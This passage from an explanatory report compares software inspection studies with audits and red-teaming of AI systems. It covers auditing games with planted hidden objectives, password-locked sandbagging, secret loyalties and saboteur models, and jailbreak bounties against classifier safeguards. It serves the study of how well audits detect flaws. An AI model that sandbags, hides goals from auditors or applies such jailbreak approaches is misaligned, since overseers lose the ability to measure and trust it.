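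Four reviewers found no more defects per thousand lines than two. Splitting two or four reviewers evenly between two sessions did no better than keeping them in one, and repairing defects between sessions didn't reliably help. The main exception was a single reviewer working in a single session, who found fewer defects than a team of two or four. The researchers dropped that arrangement early to protect the product.

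Four reviewers did no better than two. Reviewers in the larger teams each found as many defects on their own as reviewers in the smaller teams, and they rarely found the same ones, so a team of four should have had a longer list. But the larger teams rejected more issues in their meetings, and Porter and colleagues suspect that some of these were real defects. A company that sends four experts instead of two to inspect an AI system could have a similar problem if the group has to agree on each finding before reporting it.

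The experiment could have missed a modest advantage for larger teams, though it probably would have revealed a large one. The researchers couldn't know how many defects the code contained, so they compared defects found per thousand lines and relied on random assignment to even out other differences. Some groups were small, with only seven inspections by a lone reviewer and 13 by a team of four. Simulations had suggested that five inspections per arrangement could be enough to reveal a difference of 7.5 percentage points in detection rate, but this depended heavily on how much the pieces of code varied, and the real results varied widely.

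### Who the reviewers were

The same group then tried to explain why the results varied so much. *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) fits a statistical model to the number of defects found in each of the 88 inspections. The table gives each factor's sum of squares, which is larger when the factor accounts for more of the variation.

| Factor | Contribution |
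|---|---|
| Number of reviewers | 2.7 |
| One or two sessions | 1.1 |
| Repairs between sessions | 4.0 |
| Amount of code | 59.6 |
| Part of the compiler | 43.8 |
| Whether Reviewer B took part | 32.6 |
| Whether Reviewer F took part | 34.7 |
| Unexplained | 192.1 |

The presence of two particular people mattered more than eight times as much as all three organisational choices combined. Their presence, the amount of code and the part of the compiler it came from together explained about half of the variation.

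The rows for the code are weak evidence of how well the reviewers searched. Longer code usually has more defects to find, and defect counts may also vary because some parts of the compiler were harder to write and different authors wrote them at different times. The reviewer effect is more convincing because the researchers picked reviewers at random. But they chose to include B and F in the model, out of 11 people, because those two improved it most, which tends to exaggerate their importance.

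Two reviewers raised hardly any issues. Two others raised many, but their colleagues rejected most of these in the meetings. The project's own developers tended to complain about style, probably because they would have to maintain the code. Reviewer F, one of these developers, found nearly as many true defects as style problems.

*The Impact of Background and Experience on Software Inspections* (Carver, 2003) also starts from the observation that inspectors' performance varies widely even when they use the same technique. Earlier data had provided tentative evidence that detailed instructions help less experienced inspectors but can make experienced ones find fewer defects. If so, giving every member of an AI review team the same protocol could make its most experienced members less effective.

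Better methods can help too. Laitenberger and colleagues compared two ways of reading code in three studies with 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom. Some pairs of inspectors used a checklist. In other pairs, each inspector read the code from the point of view of someone who would have to use it, such as a tester, and had to produce something from it, such as a set of test cases. These pairs found more defects than the checklist pairs, with less effort per defect.

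Laitenberger and colleagues point out that people usually base checklists on past defects, so inspectors may overlook types that nobody has found before. Standard prompts for testing AI models have the same weakness. Their alternative to checklists also makes skimming harder, because an inspector can't write test cases for code without working out what it does.

Training may also matter. Porter, Siy and Votta describe a case study by Rifkin and Deimel, who noticed that companies trained reviewers to run inspection meetings but hardly taught them how to read a program. One group of 30 to 35 professionals received a day and a half of training in program comprehension. The number of defects reported by the group's customers then fell by 90%, while two other groups saw no change. A single group could have improved for other reasons, so the 90% drop is not a reliable estimate of the training's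 effect.

### Pace and time

Fagan thought that a team's ability to find errors declines after about two hours and recovers after a different activity, so he recommended at most two two-hour sessions a day. He gave 150 lines an hour as a typical speed for a code inspection meeting on systems programs, such as parts of an operating system. The Aetna inspection that produced the 82% result covered a simpler business program at 539 statements an hour.

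Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, studied review pace using two sets of data, with 371 and 246 programs, from people learning the Personal Software Process, in which programmers record their work in detail and review it themselves. Slower reviews removed a larger share of defects, even after the researchers allowed for differences in programmers' ability. Programmers who reviewed their code at 200 lines an hour or less caught more than half of the defects in it. *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016), also using data from these courses, reports that design reviews caught 53% of the defects introduced during design. These were course exercises, and the reviewers were checking their own work, so outsiders might do better or worse.

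Programmers also often repeat advice from a study of code reviews at Cisco by SmartBear, which sells code-review software. According to an article on CM Crossroads, the study's advice is to review about 200 lines at a time, and at most 400, at under 500 lines an hour. According to a passage quoted by the blogger Conley, reviewers who went faster than 450 lines an hour found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases.

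SmartBear had a commercial interest in persuading companies to hold many small reviews. Its measure, defects found per line, can also be low for a good review, since a reviewer may go quickly through a thousand lines because they are routine and contain few defects. The general advice to slow down fits with Kemerer and Paulk's results, but the exact limits deserve less trust. The Aetna inspectors were going too fast by SmartBear's standard.

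Reviewers who spend more time don't necessarily find more defects. In the Lucent data, the time a reviewer spent reading had a correlation of only 0.26 with the number of defects found, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Porter and colleagues note that finding more defects could also make the reading take longer, because the reviewer needs time to write them down. Similarly, when a long inspection of an AI system yields many findings, that doesn't prove that the extra time produced them.

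Inspections at Lucent took much longer to complete than the hours of work they required. Reading and meetings took a median of about 22 person-hours per thousand lines, or roughly seven person-hours for a typical piece of code. But the median wait from the request for an inspection to the end of the meeting was 10.5 working days, mostly because people had other things to do. When two teams of two worked in sequence and the code's author had to make repairs in between, the wait rose to about 20 days, though the researchers tried this only four times.

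NASA has tried to build guidance from much larger collections of records. Shull, Feldman and colleagues (2007), in *Full Life-Cycle Defect Management Assessment*, compiled data on 1,334 inspections with 6,110 reported defects, from three sources within the agency. They also built a prototype tool that shows inspection planners a red light if their team size, reading pace or time falls outside a recommended range. But the recommended ranges came from older data and training courses, and the researchers had not yet checked whether those ranges suited current projects. The records also didn't include the number of defects inspectors missed, so the share they found can't be calculated.

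The results in the NASA records also depend heavily on the form that inspectors fill in. In design inspections, one source recorded 84 logic defects and none for inadequate error checking, a category missing from its list. Another recorded no logic defects and 330 for inadequate error checking. The actual defects probably differed less than these counts, because the two sources sorted them under different headings. Two AI evaluators who count "deceptive" answers under different definitions could produce an equally misleading contrast.

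### Review with AI assistance

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review programs, either on their own or starting from a language model's review. The experts agreed with most of the issues the model had raised. Those who had its review found more minor issues, but they didn't find more of the serious ones, save time, or feel more confident in their work. They concentrated on the places the model had flagged and searched the rest of the code less.

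Models have improved much since that experiment, and a current one would probably raise more of the serious issues itself. Its reviews could still influence where people look, and this effect could even grow as the reviews become more convincing. A team can reduce the effect by having people write down their own findings before they see the model's. Because this keeps the two lists separate, the team can also compare them to estimate how many issues both missed.

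### Estimating what everyone missed

The usual method for estimating the total number of defects is capture–recapture, which biologists developed to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and later count the marked fish in a second catch. For inspections, one reviewer's list of defects serves as the first catch and another's as the second.

Suppose Reviewer A finds 12 defects and Reviewer B finds 10, and six of these are the same. A has found six of B's ten defects, or 60%. If A also found 60% of all the defects in the program, then A's 12 defects are 60% of the total, which must be 20. In general, the estimate is

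(A's count × B's count) / number shared.

The two reviewers have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different defects between them, which leaves an estimated four that neither found.

This calculation treats B's list as a fair sample of all the defects, which is wrong if both reviewers tend to miss the same kinds of defect. Suppose the program also has ten timing faults that neither reviewer knows how to recognise. Their lists would not change and the estimate would still be 20, but the program would have 30 defects and the reviewers would have missed 14.

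Partial blind spots can also make the estimate too low. Suppose a program has 30 defects, and each of two reviewers has a 90% chance of finding each of the ten easy ones and a 15% chance of finding each of the 20 hard ones. Each reviewer will find about 12 defects, nine easy and three hard. On average, both will find the same 8.1 easy ones and 0.45 hard ones. The formula then gives 12 × 12 / 8.55, or about 17 defects, which would mean the reviewers have missed one or two, when they have actually missed 14 or 15.

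Even if two reviewers never speak to each other, their findings can overlap heavily because both have found the easy defects. A large overlap lowers the formula's estimate of how many defects remain, so the estimate can be too low. Two copies of the same AI agent will often miss nearly the same defects, so close agreement between them is very little evidence about what they missed.

The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer looks only for security problems and the other only for calculation errors, they will share few findings even if they have found nearly everything. The same happens if they describe one defect in different words and nobody notices. If they share no findings, the formula divides by zero.

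At Lucent, Porter and colleagues planned to use capture–recapture to estimate how many defects each piece of code contained. But reviewers often found completely different defects, and the researchers concluded that the method's assumptions didn't hold. Even so, if two people with the same instructions read the same 300 lines and find different defects, at least one of them is missing a lot, and a third reader might well find more.

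For a short inspection of an AI system, the capture–recapture figure is most useful as a rough minimum, if the reviewers were looking for the same things. A team that has found 16 problems and estimates a total of 20 should say that at least a few probably remain, rather than that only four do.

### What carries over to AI systems

Inspectors can read every line of a 300-line piece of code and compare it with what the program is supposed to do, though they may misunderstand some lines. Reviewers can only sample the behaviour of a language model. So neither Fagan's 82% nor the 30 out of 45 planted defects is an estimate of what a review of an AI system will find, and there is no obvious way to convert them into one. Audits of models with planted faults give more direct evidence.

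Defects are also harder to define in an AI system. At Lucent, the researchers could ask whether a problem would make the program behave wrongly, and the programmer's repair usually answered the question. Two competent reviewers may disagree about whether a model's answer was harmful, and then they can't agree on how many defects they have found.

The software studies apply more directly to the ordinary code in an AI system, such as the code that sets an agent's permissions, controls when a safety filter runs, or records what the agent did. The same is true of the reviewers' own scoring program. Having two people spend an afternoon reading that program separately, at a sensible pace, may be a better use of a short inspection than running another thousand test prompts, because a mistake in the program can spoil every result.

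A team can read every transcript of an agent's work from a set of runs, have two people mark the problems independently, and use the overlap to estimate how many problems they missed. The estimate gives some indication of how well they read those transcripts, but no information about what the agent would have done in situations that nobody set up.

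## Experiments with faults planted in AI models

In an auditing game, one team of researchers trains a hidden flaw into a language model, and another team has limited time to identify it. These games are the closest researchers have come to measuring how likely an AI inspection is to detect a flaw.

Researchers plant a fault in a model through extra training, known as fine-tuning, because the model has no line of code they could change to create the fault. They train it on examples of the unwanted behaviour or on documents that describe it, then check that the model behaves that way. Usually they also train it not to reveal the behaviour, because many of these models do so when asked directly, which would make the fault too easy to find.

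### A model that exploits its grader

Much of the later work builds on a game from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a separate model that scores its answers. Reward models have biases, and Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit them while concealing that objective. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a copy of this model that other researchers built on an openly available model. Those researchers used invented documents, demonstrations of the behaviour, and training on preferred and rejected answers to stop it from disclosing the objective.

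According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the four human teams that investigated the original model found the objective. The estimated detection probability is therefore 75%, but with only four teams the 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 99%. All four teams inspected the same model, so the result is very weak evidence about how they would have done with a different flaw.

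Inspectors of such a model can also identify many of its habits correctly and still miss the objective behind them, which is the most important fact about the model. Shenoy and colleagues tested the copy for 52 habits, all connected to the one objective. They used an introspection adapter, a small add-on that they had trained on hundreds of other models with known planted behaviours until it made each model describe its own. Over 100 questions, the copy's answers revealed 16 of the 52 habits with the adapter attached, compared with two without it. None of the answers stated that the copy was trying to get high scores from the reward model.

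### Agents in place of human inspectors

A person can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, and expert auditors are hard to recruit. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes AI agents built to address these problems, which can play the same game as often as needed.

One agent could chat with the model from the Marks game, search its training data and use tools for reading its activations. It found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and often stuck to an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Four independent attempts with a 13% chance each would include at least one success about 42% of the time, so running more than a few agents seems to have added little. Perhaps the agents kept making the same mistakes, or the correct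 answer got lost among the wrong ones.

Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agent, so the 42% figure may overstate how well the agent performs. Another of its agents held hundreds of conversations at once with models that had other planted behaviours, and uncovered seven out of ten. It did this by producing many possibly worrying transcripts, which a person then had to read.

The tools for reading activations and searching the training data were key to winning the Marks game. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), agents won without the training data, using a tool made from two copies of the model under study. One copy describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from those words alone. Training improves both until the rebuilt activation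 is close to the original. Agents with this tool found the root cause more often than agents with the alternatives. The descriptions sometimes include false details, so users have to check anything important in another way. The tool also requires white-box access.

### The sandbagging game

In the Marks game, the inspectors only had to work out what was wrong. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by including honest models. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic prepared five models and a set of ability tests. A team of three or four inspectors had to say which models were deliberately underperforming, and on which tests. They had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations, then another 80 in which they could also train the models. These totals exclude time spent preparing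 methods beforehand.

The designers made two sandbagging models by password-locking, which means training a model to do badly unless its input contains a certain signal. Supplying the signal proves the ability is still there. Cedar, a model with 70 billion parameters, imitated one with 8 billion on almost everything. Oak did so only on hacking exercises, and its password was a two-space indentation, instead of four, in the description of its tools. The designers also gave some of the models odd but harmless habits to draw suspicion.

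The table shows how likely the inspectors thought it was that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it really was | Before training access | After training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking exercises only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, with many double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, with sudden changes of language | 91% | 49% |
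| Yew | Honest small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

Before they could train the models, the inspectors classified one of the five correctly. They caught one of the two sandbaggers and raised false alarms on all three honest models. They were willing to see only Cedar deployed. After they got training access, they classified two of the five correctly, again catching one sandbagger, and raised two false alarms. The percentages are probably exaggerated, because winning required at least 90% on a sandbagger and at most 50% on an honest model.

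Reading transcripts failed to expose Cedar because its mistakes imitated a weaker model's real mistakes. Honest models also came under suspicion. An agent that read Baobab's answers to science questions noted a score of 49.9% and suggested that the model had aimed for the middle to avoid attention. Yew was made by adding layers that did nothing to a copy of a small model, which the inspectors had been given as a trustworthy reference. They found Yew suspicious because they expected better performance from a model of its apparent size.

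Prompting worked no better. The inspectors looked for prompts that caused a surprising jump in scores, but honest models also improved, sometimes after prompts unrelated to the task.

The most useful evidence at this stage came from probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's activations. They gave high readings for Cedar across many tests. But double negatives also caused high readings, and the inspectors didn't trust the readings enough to act on them.

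The inspectors also trained suspect models on a single correct solution from a stronger model and measured how much their scores rose. Cedar's scores jumped, which exposed it. The researchers later established that training would have raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by 35 percentage points, but the inspectors ran out of time before they could set up training for exercises that involve tools. They didn't get to train Yew either, so the deadline probably caused two of the three remaining errors. The method caused the third, because Baobab, an honest model, also gained ten points on the science questions from one example.

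Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging may be easier to remove than to detect. Training on one correct example restored the full performance of both sandbaggers on the task the example came from, and evaluators can train a model this way before measuring its abilities without knowing whether it was sandbagging. Outside reviewers could do this only if the company let them train the model. They would also need correct examples, which are hard to produce for open-ended work such as research.

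Shenoy and colleagues later tried their adapter on Cedar and Oak. It produced claims of something like sandbagging in 33% of responses, compared with 16% for models with other planted flaws. The difference is a real signal, but the adapter didn't identify what the two models were doing, and a reviewer with a single suspect model would need to know the rate to expect from an honest one.

### How success varies with the flaw

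AuditBench covers more kinds of flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues gave an open model one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour with either example conversations or descriptive documents, and used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. These combinations produced 56 models. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, investigated each one and submitted ten guesses, succeeding if any was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every model and set of tools.

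The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with only a chat interface and in 58% with the most helpful tool. That tool used another model to write many fragments of text for the target to continue outside the usual chat format, where the target was more likely to reveal what it had learned. Shenoy and colleagues report 59% with their adapter and 53% with the next-best tool, but the adapter's lead may be very small given the 58% in *AuditBench*.

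Success rates varied widely between flaws, which the averages don't show. The agent with only a chat interface identified an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to mistaken users in only 17. On one version of the model, it detected a bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs, while an agent with the right tool did so in 15 of 16.

The way the researchers planted the flaw mattered as much. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. It succeeded in 22% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours. On the hardest group, the agent did worse with most tools than with chat alone.

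White-box tools helped less than one might expect from the Marks game. They raised the success rate from 40% to 47% on the easiest models and lowered it on those trained more strongly against confessing. One tool, which altered activations to make the model more honest, reduced the overall rate to 22%, because the altered model often confessed to faults it didn't have and the agent investigated them. In other cases the agent had the evidence but didn't understand it. For a model that cheated on programming tests, one tool pointed to the format of competition problems, but the agent asked generic questions about code.

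Reviewers who get white-box access for a week could have the same trouble, because they need time to learn which readings are informative for that model. The inspectors in the sandbagging game had a useful reading but never relied on it.

### What access to the training data adds

AuditBench contains no honest models, so it can't measure how often the agent would accuse one. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, measured both false alarms and missed detections. They studied services that let customers fine-tune a company's model. Some customers may use these services to remove the model's safeguards. Their agent examined eight malicious and five harmless fine-tuned models, 20 times each, and rated their risk from 0 to 10. Raising the score needed to trigger an alarm reduces false alarms but makes the agent miss more malicious models.

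| What the agent could use | Detected with no false alarms | Detected with 1% false alarms | Detected with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to the model before and after fine-tuning | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Queries and training data | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, pooling ten audits | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

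Querying the models was nearly useless on its own, because several of the malicious ones misbehaved only when a request was written in a secret code or included a trigger phrase. An agent that had read the training data could learn the code, then use it to write a harmful request and decode the answer.

Pooling ten audits helped most when the allowed false-alarm rate was lowest. At a 5% rate, the gain was much smaller. A single agent sometimes gives a harmless model a very high score. An agent that reviews ten reports and can investigate further is less likely to repeat that mistake, which is a different benefit from finding more flaws.

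The exact detection rates at low false-alarm rates are fragile because each set of tools had only 100 audits of harmless models, so a 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm. At that level, one combination of tools had a detection rate of 4.2%, and adding the ability to run code raised this to 56.2%. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the same two combinations had almost equal detection rates. Some of the false alarms were arguably correct, since harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards.

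A hint about what to look for can also help an auditor a lot. For *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), researchers trained models of three sizes to favour one politician, but only with a narrow group of users. The models did so in about 70% of test conversations with those users. Five black-box techniques never exposed the behaviour when the auditor didn't know the politician's name, even if the auditor knew which users triggered it. When the auditor knew the name, direct questions exposed it in 10% to 17% of attempts. A separate check of the training data identified planted examples even when they were a small share of the data, though it became less precise as that share fell.

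### Two hours that were enough

Anthropic has also tested the audit it runs before releasing its models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at the company, for example by deleting files, and prepared two harmless versions for comparison. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who does the same job in real audits then had two hours to judge the five models.

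The researcher classified all five correctly. The automated agent's summary and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. Individual transcripts contained plain evidence against the other two, including explicit statements of intent, but the agent omitted it when condensing thousands of transcripts into a report. The researcher found it by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for worrying behaviour.

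Two hours of human judgement worked better here than 240 person-hours did in the sandbagging game, mainly because nobody had trained these saboteurs to hide. Inspectors also did better in a practice round of the sandbagging game, with simpler models and 40 person-hours, than in the real game. In the practice round, they found one of two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other, and accused no honest model. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of how well the flaw was hidden.

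### From planted faults to real ones

Planted flaws may be easier to find than flaws that arise by accident in ordinary training, because fine-tuning on one narrow behaviour tends to leave a compact trace. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that the changes in the AuditBench models are so concentrated that a method can isolate the planted behaviour using the main direction of weight change. A flaw that builds up over months of training on mixed data may leave no such trace, and reviewers may not have an earlier version without the flaw for comparison.

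Other features of the games make the flaws harder to find. In the sandbagging game, Taylor and colleagues trained the behaviour directly into the weights, so the models never had to reason about it in writing. A model that sandbags for its own reasons might have to plan when and how to do it, and reviewers could catch that in its written reasoning. The researchers accept that their approach is probably too pessimistic about today's systems, but they chose it to represent a malicious developer or a future model that doesn't need to reason in writing. They also note that real sandbaggers might resist training better than password-locked models do, which would make their most encouraging result too optimistic.

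Inspectors in most games also know that there is something to find. In AuditBench, an agent that finds nothing after an hour therefore has good reason to keep looking, and it isn't penalized if nine of its ten guesses are wrong. A reviewer of a real system may reasonably stop at that point, and can't publish ten accusations in the hope that one is true. For equally well-hidden flaws and equally capable inspectors, real detection rates are therefore probably lower than AuditBench's, though current agents are stronger than Claude Haiku 4.5, which would raise real rates. Including honest models solves part of the problem, but inspectors in the sandbagging game still knew that the designers were trying to fool them, which may have made them too suspicious.

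The designers of these experiments mostly don't claim to have measured a general detection probability. Taylor and colleagues used ten models, counting the practice round, and one team of inspectors at a time, which they say is too little for any statistical guarantee. They value the games for exposing ways an inspection can fail. Sheshadri and colleagues did far more runs, but all their main results come from variants of one open model. They vary how they plant the flaws to address doubts about realism, and warn that a benchmark using only one method could give false confidence in tools that fail on harder models. Nobody yet knows which of their methods produces flaws most like those that arise naturally.

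Suppose a review team nevertheless took its detection probability from AuditBench, and put the chance of a hidden flaw at 30% before the inspection. With the best tool's success rate of 58%, a clean result would lower that chance to about 15%. With the 22% average for the hardest models, it would lower it only to 25%. Neither estimate would apply to cryptographic backdoors that no efficient test can find, or to a model that behaves well because it recognises the audit.

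An inspection team could get a more relevant figure by testing itself. The company could prepare a few versions of the model under review, some with planted flaws and some without, and mix them in with the real one. The result would apply only to flaws like the planted ones, but it would measure the same people working with the same tools and deadline as in the real inspection.

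## Red-teaming records: how findings accumulate with hours

Most experiments with planted faults give a detection rate for a single deadline. Red-teaming records involve real faults and can show how the chance of a finding grows with the hours spent. Companies and government testers have published several such records since 2025, but researchers first tried to collect them more than thirty years ago.

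### Timing intruders in the 1990s

Reliability engineers measure how long a system runs before it fails. In *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting*, Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1993) sought a similar measure for security, but argued that elapsed time was the wrong one, since a system can stay intact simply because nobody attacks it. They proposed measuring attackers' effort instead, and defining security as the probability that a system survives a given amount of it. Effort would have to include skill, experience and money as well as hours, and they didn't know whether these could be combined into one number. Most red-teaming reports today count only hours or attempts.

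For their pilot experiment, the researchers let a small group of final-year computing students attack a network of 22 Unix workstations while other people were using them. The researchers planted no weaknesses. They picked students who worked with computers in their spare time because they worried that nobody would break in.

Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, used data from intrusion experiments to suggest that an attack has three phases. In the learning phase, attackers are finding their way around and rarely succeed. *Security intrusion process* (1997), a companion paper, attributes any break-in at this stage to luck. In the standard attack phase, success is much more likely. In the innovative phase, attackers have to come up with something new and again rarely succeed.

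During the standard phase, the times between break-ins followed an exponential distribution, as happens when the chance of success in the next hour stays the same however long the attackers have been working. Jonsson and Olovsson noted that the mathematics of reliability could therefore apply to security, at least for that phase.

### What a clean ten-hour test is worth

If testers succeed at a constant rate, the chance that they find nothing in t hours is e^(−t/m), where m is the average number of hours to a first success. Suppose every system of a certain kind has a universal jailbreak, and experts need 40 hours on average to find it. A team that tests one of these systems for ten hours will miss the jailbreak with probability e^(−10/40), or about 78%.

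The detection probability is therefore 22%. As with the hardest AuditBench models, a test that found nothing would lower a 30% chance of a flaw only to 25%. Even 40 hours of testing, the average time needed to find the flaw, would miss it 37% of the time, because a few very long searches raise the average. The team would need 120 hours for a 95% chance of finding it.

The rule of three also works with hours in place of trials. A team that finds nothing in T hours can say with 95% confidence that the average time to a first success is at least T/3. If the team finds nothing in ten hours, that minimum is only about 3.3 hours, which is little reassurance.

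### Anthropic's two tests in 2025

In 2025, Anthropic published the results of two large tests of its constitutional classifiers, separate models that screen the requests sent to a language model and the answers it gives. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first test, a private bounty that ran for two months. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 actively participated. It offered up to $15,000 for a single method that got the guarded model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

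The testers spent more than 3,000 hours. The best estimate from usage logs is 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), but it relies partly on self-reported hours and may be too high. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. Anthropic concluded that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

The second test was a public demonstration in February 2025, open to anyone for a week. It had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post that accompanied the paper, 339 people took part and spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline case, while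 the other two had answers to every question but no single method general enough to count as universal.

The universal jailbreak came near the end of the demonstration. On 9 February, The Decoder reported, Jan Leike of Anthropic announced that one person had passed every level after an estimated 3,700 hours of collective effort, but that no universal method had yet appeared. The demonstration ended the next day. Because Anthropic's final total is also about 3,700 hours, nobody can say exactly how many hours of effort preceded the universal jailbreak, but a five-day demonstration would have ended without one.

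The invited testers found no universal jailbreak and the public did, but both results could easily have come from systems of the same strength. If universal jailbreaks turn up once in 3,700 hours on average, a test of 3,000 hours will find none 44% of the time, and one of 4,720 hours will find none 28% of the time.

The conditions also differed. The prototype in the private bounty refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product, and Anthropic had reworked the system to refuse far fewer harmless requests by the time of the public demonstration. Participants in the demonstration could also check their answers against an automatic grader as often as they liked, while testers in the bounty got one retry after feedback for most of its duration. Each difference probably made the demonstration easier to beat, but two tests are not enough to show how much each one mattered.

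### What counts as a success

The private bounty's results look worse under a looser definition of failure. In nine of the 113 reports, the guarded model answered more than six of the ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Sharma and colleagues discount many of the high-scoring answers because the testers had found ways to exploit the grading, and under a stricter standard no report had more than five successful answers. Still, the programmer Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, since a method that worked on only some of the questions would also have shown worrying gaps.

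One report looked like a universal jailbreak at first. It relied on a deployment mistake that let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues didn't count it because the classifiers had worked. That makes sense for a paper about classifiers, but an attacker wouldn't care which part of the system had failed.

The grader in the public demonstration made mistakes too. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, including 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic found that 0.26% of all submissions would have received a different grade on a second run, and regraded the work of two people who had stopped one level short.

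### The 2026 successors

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compare four later versions of the defence, again through paid bounties. They count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The table separately lists the number of attacks that got answers to all eight.

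| System | Queries | High-risk finds | Answered all eight | Hours the finders reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 on average, for the four |
| Classifier that reads request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100, for the one |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 33 on average |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 |

The first row is a reason for caution about the 2025 bounty. The system in that row has the same basic design as the prototype that held for thousands of hours, with one classifier for requests and another for answers, yet testers found four methods that worked on every question. Its settings were much looser than the prototype's, so some of the difference is to be expected. But Cunningham and colleagues describe two kinds of attack that the earlier testing had not found.

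The last column counts only the hours of testers who succeeded, so it doesn't show how long a test would need to be to have a good chance of finding a problem. The one high-risk find in the final version took its finder 30 hours, but testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on that system altogether. Under a constant rate, the average time to a success is the total number of hours, including those of testers who found nothing, divided by the number of successes. The figures of 27, 33 and 100 hours also cover only successful testers, and the paper gives total hours only for the final version.

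That version had the lowest rate of high-risk finds per query, about a quarter of the older design's, but the comparison is shaky because it rests on a single find. At the older design's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced between three and four high-risk finds on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer versions together are better evidence of improvement, with eight high-risk finds in 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the older design's rate.

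For the last two versions, Anthropic also raised the top reward to $35,000 and cut the rewards for less general attacks. Some testers may therefore not have bothered to report a method that worked on only six questions.

By the rule of three, 1,736 hours without a universal jailbreak suggest that testers like these would need at least 580 hours on average to find one in the final version. This estimate applies only to similar testers. According to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks in the two-stage version, with substantial effort and automated tools, although bounty participants had found none in 569,000 queries.

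### Expert hours at the UK AI Security Institute

A few skilled people can find weaknesses much faster than a large crowd. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems, released six months apart, that its red team attacked with requests about biological misuse. The team found a universal jailbreak for both, as it had for every system it had tested up to then. The first took one expert ten minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The second took more than seven hours and required a new method.

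Each figure comes from a single search, so some of the gap could be luck. If findings arrive at a constant rate, two equally strong systems would show a gap of forty times or more in this direction in about one of every 41 pairs. Luck alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, and the need for a new method also points to a real improvement. But a single search gives only a rough estimate of the average time. If one search of the second system took seven hours, a 95% interval for its average runs from about two hours to about 280.

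A system can also be well defended in one area and weak in another. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the leader of the institute's red team, reports that jailbreaking the same model took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful requests. A reader who sees "seven hours" therefore needs to know what the testers were asking for. The institute attributes such differences mainly to how much work a company has put into its defences, and it found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack.

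In May 2026, The Decoder reported that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the safeguards against hacking in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious request that OpenAI had supplied, including long agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify the final version. The six-hour figure therefore applies only to a version from before the public release, and nobody has published a figure for the released version.

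These hours can include a lot of automated testing. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the team sending thousands of automated prompts to another system until it complied. A tester working by hand for six hours might send a few hundred.

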